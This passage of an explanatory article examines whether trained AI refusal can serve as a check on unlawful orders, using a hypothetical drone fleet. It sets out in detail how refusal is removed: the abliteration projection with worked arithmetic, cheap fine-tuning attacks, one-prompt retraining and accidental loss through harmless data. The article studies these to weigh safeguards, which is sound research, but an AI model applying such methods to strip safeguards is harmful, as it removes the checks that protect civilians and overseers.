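# Fleet-wide removal of AI refusal through one fine-tune, weight edit or universal jailbreak

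## What is the claim about fleet-wide removal of refusal?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. As governments and armed forces hand more work to AI, some lawyers, researchers and companies hope that trained refusal could also stop unlawful orders, much as a soldier's conscience sometimes does. The counterargument is that refusal depends on the numbers stored in a model, and a small change can remove it from every machine running that model at once.

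Suppose a president orders a thousand soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd. Officers can pass the order on or hold it back, and soldiers can obey, aim high or put down their rifles, so nobody can be sure beforehand how many will obey. A Lawfare article discusses a similar hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy commando team to assassinate a rival. Members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse, and the law professor Jack Goldsmith calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on officials.

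Now the president gives the same order to a thousand armed drones, each running a copy of one AI model. If the developer trained the model well, all thousand refuse to fire, which is a better result than with the soldiers. Then a technician working for the president alters the model and sends it out as a software update. When the president repeats the order, all thousand drones fire, and nobody has had to persuade, frighten or replace a thousand people.

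The drones are imaginary, but the questions they raise already shape real contracts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes supplying the Pentagon with models only through the cloud and keeping them off devices in the field, where they might end up directing autonomous weapons. A fleet can also consist of software. A thousand agents that run copies of one model, or that all call one copy on a server, are in the same position as the drones.

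### The hope that machines will refuse

Pollard and Grimal, in *The duty to take precautions in hostilities, and the disobeying of orders*, ask whether a robot should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want the law to require AI agents to refuse such orders in high-stakes settings such as government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve whoever instructs them and break the law whenever that is advantageous. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent, and the agents hack the opponent's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

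Anthropic has written a version of this hope into the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It argues that illegitimate power grabs have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that soldiers can question unlawful commands, whereas a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones.

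There is also an objection in principle to giving machines this role. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, argues that a person whom a weapon stops from breaking the law has not followed the law, because the machine has taken the choice away. That objection would hold even if nobody could remove a refusal. The fleet argument is more practical and concerns whether the refusal would still be in place when it was needed.

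### How a model comes to refuse

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program takes an input, such as a typed order or a camera image, and computes an output from it through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. Two machines with the same weights and program have the same model.

During training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. A language model first learns to predict text this way. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Most refusals come from this step. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning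 as teaching chat models both to obey harmless requests and to refuse harmful ones. With enough examples, the model also refuses harmful requests that never appeared in its training.

A trained refusal is a tendency stored in the same weights as the model's vocabulary and arithmetic, rather than a line of code that reads "do not fire on civilians". It can therefore cover situations that no programmer listed, but anyone who can change the weights can also change the refusal.

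Refusing differs from other ways of failing to carry out a request. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) count a response as a refusal only when the model says it cannot respond for safety or policy reasons. They keep separate categories for evasive answers and for cases where the model lacks the information. By that standard, a drone that holds its fire because it cannot find the target has not refused.

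### Safeguards that sit outside the model

Holland Michel's term "agentic refusal" is broader than trained refusal and covers any computerized system that rejects or departs from an instruction in order to serve a higher goal. For example, a drone's flight software might lock the weapon whenever the target is inside a no-fire zone on its map. Because this rule is ordinary code, it works the same way whichever model issues the command, and changing the model's weights doesn't affect it. It is also rigid, since it cannot protect a hospital that is missing from the map. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same distinction when they propose AI agents with a general disposition to obey the law, instead of the older idea of hard-coding a few fixed legal rules.

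A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that inspects the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything forbidden. FitzGerald and colleagues probably ran into filters when they put military questions to commercial models and sometimes got a blank response. They recorded the blanks separately, on the grounds that such "runtime guardrails" are much easier to change or remove than a model's core behavior. So a filter can keep working after an edit to the main model's weights and still be the weaker safeguard, because whoever runs the software around the model may be able to switch it off.

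Usage policies and contracts restrict the customer, and the supplier can enforce them by going to court or ending the contract. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon rejected those limits in February 2026. Such limits don't change the model itself, which may well carry out a use that its supplier has forbidden.

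In practice, suppliers combine these safeguards. OpenAI, for example, says publicly that it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training, that it runs and updates its own classifiers, that its security-cleared staff stay involved, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Only the safety training concerns trained refusal, and the fleet argument is about what happens when that refusal is the safeguard that has to be relied on.

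### The argument in four premises

1. The check on unlawful orders in an automated force consists of trained refusals.
2. Someone with the right access can remove trained refusals cheaply.
3. All the units in the fleet share the weights, or receive the inputs, through which the removal works.
4. The refusals of human soldiers do not depend on any such single cause.

Therefore the machine check can vanish from every unit at once, in a way that the human check cannot.

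Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together from one shared cause. For example, a hospital that keeps all its backup generators in the basement can lose every one of them in a flood, however many it has. Adding a thousand more drones with the same weights does not help for the same reason.

Easy removal of refusal would not matter much if each drone had its own model, because the technician would have to repeat the work a thousand times. Sharing weights is harmless as long as the refusals hold, and it has the advantage that good training reaches every copy. Anthropic encourages Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, and to treat its answer as more like a policy than an individual choice. The danger comes from combining easy removal with shared weights, because one technician can then change the policy for every copy. The premise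 about soldiers adds the comparison with human refusal. Without it, the argument would establish that machine refusal is fragile but not whether human refusal is any better.

The conclusion is also about what *can* happen. How likely it is depends on who has access, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to misuse it.

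### Three routes to the same result

Someone can stop a model from refusing by editing its weights directly, retraining it, or finding an input that gets around the refusal. These methods differ in what they require and in their lasting effects.

| Route | Access it needs | Does it change the weights? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | The weights themselves | Yes | Yes, in that copy and in every copy made from it, until someone installs a clean version |
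| Retraining (fine-tuning) | The weights, or a service that retrains the model for customers; also a set of training examples | Yes | Yes, on the same terms as a weight edit |
| Input (jailbreak) | A way to send the model text or other input, or to write its standing instructions | No | Only while the input is present, and only in units that receive it |

Fine-tuning and weight editing both change the model's weights. Fine-tuning repeats the kind of training that produced the refusal, but with examples that discourage it. Arditi and colleagues present their weight edit as simpler because it needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers. They tested the underlying method on 13 openly available chat models. Weights altered by either method can be copied to every unit like ordinary files. The person in charge of updates could repair the fleet just as easily by distributing a clean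 version, if they wanted to.

The input route leaves the weights unchanged and exploits how the model responds to what it reads. A universal jailbreak is an input, or a form of input, that works for many forbidden requests rather than being tuned to one. This distinction may matter less for a fleet, since a thousand drones could all receive the same order in the same words. But each drone would have its own camera view and record of earlier messages, and an input that works in one setting may fail in another.

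### What would make each premise false

If a human officer has to confirm every shot, or a coded rule locks the weapon, then trained refusals are only part of the check and the first premise is false as stated. Anthropic writes that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. The premise could also fail if trained refusals were never a real check. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and found that how often a model refused was unrelated to how well it complied with the laws of war when it did take part. None of the models refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were as violent as others, and refusals that depend on the region are a poor substitute for a conscience even before anyone tampers with them.

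The claim that refusal can be removed with little money or effort is best judged against what it would take to train a new model without refusals or to win over a thousand soldiers. The claim would be false if removal took about as much as either, if it damaged the model so badly that the drones could no longer fly a mission, or if refusal had many separate parts and an attacker had to find them all. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this last possibility some support. The study compared 11 categories of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct patterns inside the model. Several components of refusal remained after an edit of the kind that Arditi and colleagues used. But the study also found a core that the different kinds of refusal share, which is evidence against that possibility.

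Whether drones share the same model depends partly on how a force buys its models. If it bought them from several suppliers, or let no single office update every unit, one change would no longer affect a thousand drones. But different weights would not be enough on their own if the same jailbreak worked on all of the models or if one person could order every supplier to make the same change.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give the best statement of why soldiers' refusals might be independent. A soldier can decline to fire out of compassion, for moral reasons, or on an unforeseen impulse they may never explain, whereas an autonomous weapon, they argue, makes the outcome fixed. But they also acknowledge that soldiers face heavy organizational and social pressures. Such pressures can act on a whole army at once, as can propaganda or the selection of loyal units. The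 threat of prosecution is also a shared cause, so if soldiers refuse mainly because they fear a trial, a president who credibly promises pardons removes that reason for all of them at once. The premise of independence is safest for refusals that come from private conviction, and there are historical examples both of soldiers who refused and of whole units that did not.

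## How can one edit to the weights remove refusal?

To make the drones fire, a technician needs to change the weights in a way that removes the refusals and leaves the rest of the model working. The edit that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024 comes close to this in many chat models and takes only a short calculation. Developers call this kind of edit abliteration. It exploits how a model represents a request while processing it.

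### Activations as vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called an activation. The activations then pass through a series of layers, each of which uses the model's weights to compute new numbers from the activations and adds the result to them. After the last layer, the final token's activation determines how the answer begins, for example with "Sure" or "Sorry".

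A list of numbers is called a vector. A vector of two numbers, such as (5, 5), can be drawn on graph paper as a point or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so they can't be drawn, but the same arithmetic works.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions among these vectors. For example, if the activations for cheerful sentences lie mostly to one side of those for gloomy sentences, the direction from gloomy to cheerful represents mood, and moving an activation along it tends to make the output more cheerful. Arditi and colleagues looked for a similar direction for refusal.

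### Finding the direction and removing it

The researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is an arrow that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing this arrow by its length gives the refusal direction, r, which has length one.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing the difference by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

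Now take a new request with the activation x = (5, 5). To measure how far x extends along r, multiply the matching numbers and add them up, which gives r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The edit subtracts exactly that amount of r:

x' = x − r(r·x) = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This operation, called a projection, does not change the part of the activation at right angles to r.

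The formula turns both averages, (5, 6) and (2, 2), into (0.32, −0.24). This could stop a model from refusing, because the average harmful request is now the same as the average harmless one and the later layers no longer receive the difference that would have triggered a refusal. Individual requests still differ in all the other directions, so the model can still tell a question about poison from one about yoga.

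When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing. They also added the direction to the activations for harmless instructions, and the models refused those. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. The second test matters because a crude edit might stop refusals just by breaking the model, but a broken model seems unlikely to start refusing requests about yoga.

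### Making the change permanent

The projection described so far happens while the model runs, so every drone would need extra software to do it. But the same projection can be built into the weights.

The weights of a layer form a table, and the layer's contribution to an activation is a weighted sum of the table's columns. Applying the projection once to every column removes its component along the refusal direction r, so no weighted sum of the columns can have one either. For example, the column (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and twice that, (1.6, −1.2), also has no component along r. An activation is entirely a sum of such contributions, so after the edit no request can make the model produce the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues prove that the edited weights give exactly the same results as projecting every activation during use.

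A drone needs no new software to load the edited weights, and every copy of them lacks the same refusal behavior. There is no separate "refusal off" setting that a later operator could find and reverse.

### How well the original edit worked

Arditi and colleagues tested five families of open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They estimated that the computing needed to edit a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5. That is far less than the cost of training such a model, and it is the best single piece of evidence that removal is cheap.

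The edited models also kept most of their abilities. The largest Llama 3 model's score fell only from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, dropping by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the test asks about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

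The edit's effect on refusal was much less even. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for the edited Llama-2 7B was 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) and 79.9% without it. For the 70-billion-weight version, the rates were 4.4% and 62.9%, while for a comparable Qwen model the prompt made little difference. The Llama-2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the gap.

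So a model can have more than one source of refusal, and an edit may remove one and miss another. This gives a fleet only modest protection, because a person who can replace the weights can usually rewrite the standing instructions too. The higher figures are therefore probably closer to what a controller could achieve.

Even the lower figure, 22.6%, is uncertain. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, got 0% when they tried to reproduce it in their own setup. When they removed several directions from the same model instead of one, the success rate rose to 59%.

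### One direction or several

That result is part of a wider dispute over whether refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that it does not. Instead of relying on averages, they searched by computer for directions that control refusal, and found cones of them. A cone is the set of all directions that lie between a few basic ones, as northeast lies between north and east. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five basic directions.

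Several refusal directions could still act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They therefore set a stricter standard, that removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged in every layer, and several refusal directions met it. In one small model, removing more of these directions together raised the success rate step by step, and removing four or more gave a higher rate than removing the single averaged direction.

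*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a core shared by 11 kinds of refusal. Pushing a model along the direction for any one kind had nearly the same effect, but the effect of removing a direction depended more on which direction it was. In Gemma 2, no direction taken from a single kind of refusal eliminated more than about 14% of refusals across the whole test set. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81% in that model, and between 70% and 87% across the three models in the study. Removing one direction can thus eliminate most refusals if it is computed from varied enough examples.

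The several directions that Piras and colleagues removed were closely related, which may explain why there is evidence both for a single refusal direction and for several. Removing them worked better than removing a single direction on all eight models tested. It raised the success rate from 15% to 88% on Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 96% on Gemma 2 9B. The success rate was lower, at 26%, on the one model that had extra training meant to block harmful output.

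Additional directions matter to the fleet argument because of the work they add for the attacker. These studies don't suggest that refusal has hundreds of independent parts, each entangled with a useful ability. Finding five or six directions takes more work than finding one, but the projection is the same and the result is still a single file of edited weights. So far, evidence against the single-direction account has mostly led to more thorough edits.

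### Newer models and different designs

The original experiments used models that are now more than two years old. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from several open-model families, using 972 harmful requests and an automatic judge to count refusals. The results for the four larger newer models were:

| Model | Refusals before any edit | After the simplest one-direction edit | After a refined one-direction edit | After removing several directions | After an edit that uses no direction |
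|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 74% | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 90% | 40% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84% | 68% | 65% | 42% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 29% | 4% | 7% | 4% |

The simplest edit, which is closest to the original method, failed completely on Gemma 4 and did little to Qwen3.8, but for every model in the table, at least one other edit brought refusals down to 14% or less. Testing only the simplest edit would therefore wrongly suggest that newer models resist removal. Removing several directions did worse than the refined one-direction edit on three of the four models, so the number of directions does not explain the differences.

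Newer models were not consistently more or less resistant than older ones. The refined edit left 4% of refusals in the older OLMo model and 65% in the newer one. The edit that uses no direction left 27% in the older Gemma model and almost none in the newer one. Young concludes that resistance depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort spent, and not simply on a model's age.

Part of the resistance comes from the models' design rather than their safety training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, an extra step rescales each layer's output, some numbers more than others, before adding it to the activation. In the two-number example, the edited column (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r. If the model then doubles the first number, the column becomes (1.6, −0.6), and 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it has a component along r again. Correcting for this reduced refusals in Gemma 4 by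 a further 20 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's average ability by 21 points.

These figures are rough because Young ran each edit only once on the larger models, and repeat runs on smaller ones typically varied by about nine points. The study also limited how long the search for each edit could run. Some edited versions that other people had already published did better, with 1.4% of refusals left in Qwen3.8 and 0.7% in Olmo 3.1, and less than a point of change in average ability. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from editing, since someone else may be using a better edit.

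### What the edit costs in ability

Editing the weights to remove refusal can also make a model worse at other tasks. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured this damage in models of 7 to 14 billion weights and found that mathematics suffered most. Depending on the model and the editing method, changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, more than a quarter of the original score. Mathematics may be sensitive because a small error in one step spoils every later step. However, two of the simpler methods lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so the edit does not always cause heavy damage.

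Removing refusal can also make a model more willing to do a task without making it much better at it. The 2026 comparison by Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on the security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. It cites another in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never caused refusals. A commander might get a drone that obeys every order but underestimates the risks of carrying it out. None of these experiments tested flying, navigation or target recognition, so it is unknown how much of the damage would carry over to a drone.

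### Recognizing harm without refusing

Researchers calculate the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so removing it might make a model unable to recognize harm. Arditi and colleagues left this open, noting that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's message. Activations at the last token of the request itself grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last added token grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, the activation at the request's last token usually still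 fell in the harmful group.

To test whether this was more than a correlation, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the activations of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, pushing against the refusal direction, which resembles what the weight edit does, did not make the models call the requests harmless.

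The researchers also retrained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then complied with new harmful requests, yet the internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. But some requests rewritten to be persuasive did change that measure, so the models both complied and represented the request as harmless.

A model can even detect harm partway through its own answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined attacks that disguise a harmful request so that the model's activations look harmless. The harmfulness signal returned once the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late to change course. They then trained models so that a signal of harm would also trigger refusal, which cut the average success rate of such attacks to less than a quarter of its previous level. But they designed this defense for attackers who can only send text, and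 explicitly excluded those who edit the weights.

### Is refusal a conscience?

In people, conscience usually means both judging that an act is wrong and holding back because of that judgment. Evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that a model has something like the judgment, and that safety training connects it to refusal. An edit can cut that connection and leave the rest in place. The edited drone would then be more like a soldier who sees that the crowd is peaceful and fires anyway than one who has come to believe that the crowd is dangerous.

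Soldiers also act against their own judgment, under orders or out of fear. But a soldier who does so may still hesitate, aim high, or testify afterwards, because the judgment continues to affect what they do. The retrained models complied even though the signal of harm remained. That signal also may not amount to a judgment. Zhao and colleagues measure a model's "belief" by whether its activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones, which doesn't show whether the model cares about harm.

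There is also evidence that models can fail to refuse when nobody has tampered with them or disguised the request. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-weight models questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The models usually refused some of these questions when the questions were open-ended, but almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form with an instruction to answer with a letter. In one of the two models, the multiple-choice versions were only about a third as similar to the refusal direction. A person who objects to helping with a weapon would not normally drop the objection because the question was multiple choice.

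At least in models like these, trained refusal looks like a learned response that usually follows when a model detects harm, but that a change of format or weights can prevent. "Conscience" is therefore a misleading word for it. The harm signal might still be useful as an alarm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads it directly, and in one model it caught 75% of the persuasive attacks that had succeeded, against 18% for a dedicated filter model. It also kept working after the retraining they tried. But like any filter, the detector is a separate safeguard that a controller may be able to switch off.

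### What remains untested on the largest models

All of these experiments used open models, and most used small ones. Zhao and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 8 billion weights, Piras and colleagues with models of up to 14 billion, and the newer models in the 2026 comparison had at most 32 billion. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion and warned that their findings might not hold for larger models or for the best proprietary ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models of 70 billion weights or more, where refusal might have more backup parts. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in one family supported cones with more dimensions, which is some evidence for that concern.

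These studies don't show how much refusal a weight edit would remove from the largest closed models, how much it would reduce their abilities, or whether they would still detect harm afterwards. Only the developers can test this, because the edit requires access to the weights.

How much this gap matters depends on the fleet. A drone that carries its own model has limited space and power for computing, so it may well run a model close in size to those researchers have tested. FitzGerald and colleagues have already applied abliteration to a military language model. If a fleet instead calls a large closed model in the cloud, the edit is less tested and requires access to the supplier's weights.

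## How little retraining removes refusal, and can a model resist it?

Unlike a weight edit, retraining doesn't always require access to the model's weights, because some AI companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company fine-tunes its own model on them, and the customer uses the new model without receiving its weights. An army might use such a service to teach a model its vocabulary and report formats. A technician could also use it to teach the model to stop refusing, which takes very few examples.

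### The first experiments

In October and November 2023, four research teams published evidence that a small fine-tune could undo a developer's safety training. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The fine-tuned model then answered most of 330 other harmful requests, on topics from malware to fraud.

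In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues retrained eight open models from five organizations, using 100 examples and about an hour on a graphics processor (GPU). By their count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples for the safety training of Llama 2, one of the eight.

Larger models were no harder to retrain. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023) used a single GPU to remove nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2023) used OpenAI's retraining service to do the same to GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

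| Study | Model | Training examples | Cost | Harmful requests answered before | Harmful requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open models | 100 | One GPU-hour | 0% to 25.5% | 98% to 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Not published | Under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

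These percentages are only roughly comparable. Qi and colleagues counted an answer only if an automatic judge gave it the highest score for harm, while Lermen and colleagues counted everything except refusals. But the change is so large in every row that the choice of measure hardly matters.

The effect also spread well beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues tested their models on three kinds of harmful request left out of the training. One Llama 2 model, retrained only in English, answered 98.5% of harmful requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French. A technician who wanted obedient drones would therefore probably not need an example of every unlawful order.

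The retrained models also lost little ability. GPT-4's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and a Llama 2 model's average over six tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1. These losses are smaller than the worst damage from weight edits, although again nobody tested flying or target recognition. The retrained GPT-4 at first declined 6 of 16 harder requests that Zhan and colleagues wrote, and complied only after further conversation.

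The computing cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Its own experiments took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The resulting file was less than 100 megabytes, which would be a small software update for a fleet, and anyone could add it to their own copy of the model.

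### Why a few examples undo so much training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ten examples can outweigh a hundred thousand because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so "I cannot" leads most naturally to a refusal and "Sure, here is" to an answer. A model can therefore learn to refuse just by learning to open with the right few words, because it can complete the refusal from its ordinary knowledge of language.

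The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 2 that had never had safety training, which answered 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its replies with an apology and the words "but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. They also compared how models predicted each token of a harmful answer before and after safety training. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

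Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. The example refusals people write for training refuse from the start, so they don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's own replies. But once the model always opens with a refusal, it almost never gets to the middle of a harmful answer, so this training has few chances to penalize it for continuing.

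Fine-tuning then acts most strongly on exactly these opening tokens. It adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the example answer, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token given the first, and so on. If the example begins with "Sure" and a safety-trained model gives this word a probability of 1 in 1,000, the word adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. A word in the middle of the answer, to which the model already gives a probability of 1 in 2, adds only about 0.7. The first changes to the weights therefore mainly make "Sure" more likely, and once the reply begins that way, the model can already continue it.

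Qi and colleagues retrained a Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. So the retraining did not have to teach the model anything about causing harm. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a retrained model's internal signal of harm hardly changes.

All this evidence comes from models that write paragraphs. A drone's model might output only a short command, such as "hold" or "fire". The opening is then the whole reply, so the model has no chance to refuse later in it, unless it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

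### From ten examples to one prompt

By February 2026, the training data needed had shrunk to a single prompt. Microsoft (2026) used one to undo the safety training of 15 open models, with a method it calls GRP-Obliteration. The models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and had 7 to 20 billion weights. The underlying technique rewards the better of several answers that a model gives. Developers often use it to make models safer, but Microsoft changed the reward to favor compliance.

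The prompt was a fairly mild one about fake news that mentioned neither violence nor crime, yet training on it made GPT-OSS more willing to comply in every category of a broad safety test. The method takes more work than "one prompt" suggests, because the model has to write many answers and a second model has to score them. It also requires control over what the training rewards, which anyone who holds the weights has. Microsoft adds that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real uses.

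A supplier that keeps the weights can at least inspect the examples customers upload. OpenAI tightened its checks after Zhan and colleagues reported their results, but their training examples still got through. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) describes a similar test in which OpenAI's filter blocked harmful training sets for GPT-4. Harmless sets passed, but training on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

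An attacker can also design examples that remove refusal without containing anything harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, which encouraged general obedience, and none of the filters they tried flagged them. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised the share of harmful requests it answered from zero to 87.3%. Inspecting the data is therefore less effective against careful attackers.

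### Losing refusals by accident

If harmless examples can remove refusals, a customer can remove them without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For a Llama 2 model, the same data raised the share from 0.3% to 16.1%.

More recent work has found both larger and smaller effects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained models that had refused almost every harmful request. After 100 harmless examples, some models answered as many as 85.7% of the harmful requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples chosen at random did about as much damage as those chosen to conflict most or least with the safety training, so screening out suspicious examples would not have helped.

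Guo and colleagues also found that, after such training, the model's internal signal for refusing grew stronger from layer to layer much as before. But the signal for complying now rose earlier and ended higher, so it determined the first word of the reply.

The length and subject of the training also affect how much refusal is lost. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, started with a Llama 3.1 model that answered 1.5% of harmful requests. Five passes through a set of database-programming examples raised this to 28.5%, and twenty passes raised it to 45%. With school mathematics, the figures were 7.6% and 14.5%. Performance on the intended task generally kept improving during the longer runs, so a team that measured only task performance would have had reason to continue training.

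The average loss looks milder outside the laboratory. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited published models that other people had derived from two small base models. Eight models derived from a Llama base scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's safety-trained version. That average includes Meta's original model from before its safety training, and without it the loss is about 3 points. Two of the eight lost more than 14 points, and one gained 6. Models derived from a Qwen base showed no average loss.

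Upgrading a model's reasoning might have a similar side effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two published versions of the open model OLMo 3. On one test, the version trained to reason at length gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary version. But the two versions also differed in their training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

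These results mean that a fleet's refusals could weaken without any president or technician intending it. Suppose a maintenance team retrains the drones' model on new radio procedures, checks that it has learned them, and sends it to all thousand drones. Every drone now has the same gap in its refusals. The gap may be hard to spot, because harmless training weakens some refusals more than others. Qi and colleagues found that refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most weakened. A quick test with a few other kinds of request might miss the gap.

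### Can training make refusals harder to remove?

If refusals are fragile because they depend on the opening of a reply, one remedy is to train the rest of the reply too. In 2024, Qi and colleagues did this with examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn back to a refusal, which made the model more robust against several kinds of jailbreak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from a different training method. Its measure of how strongly safety training suppresses the words of a harmful answer between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard training. Models trained this way were also harder to attack by supplying the start of a harmful answer.

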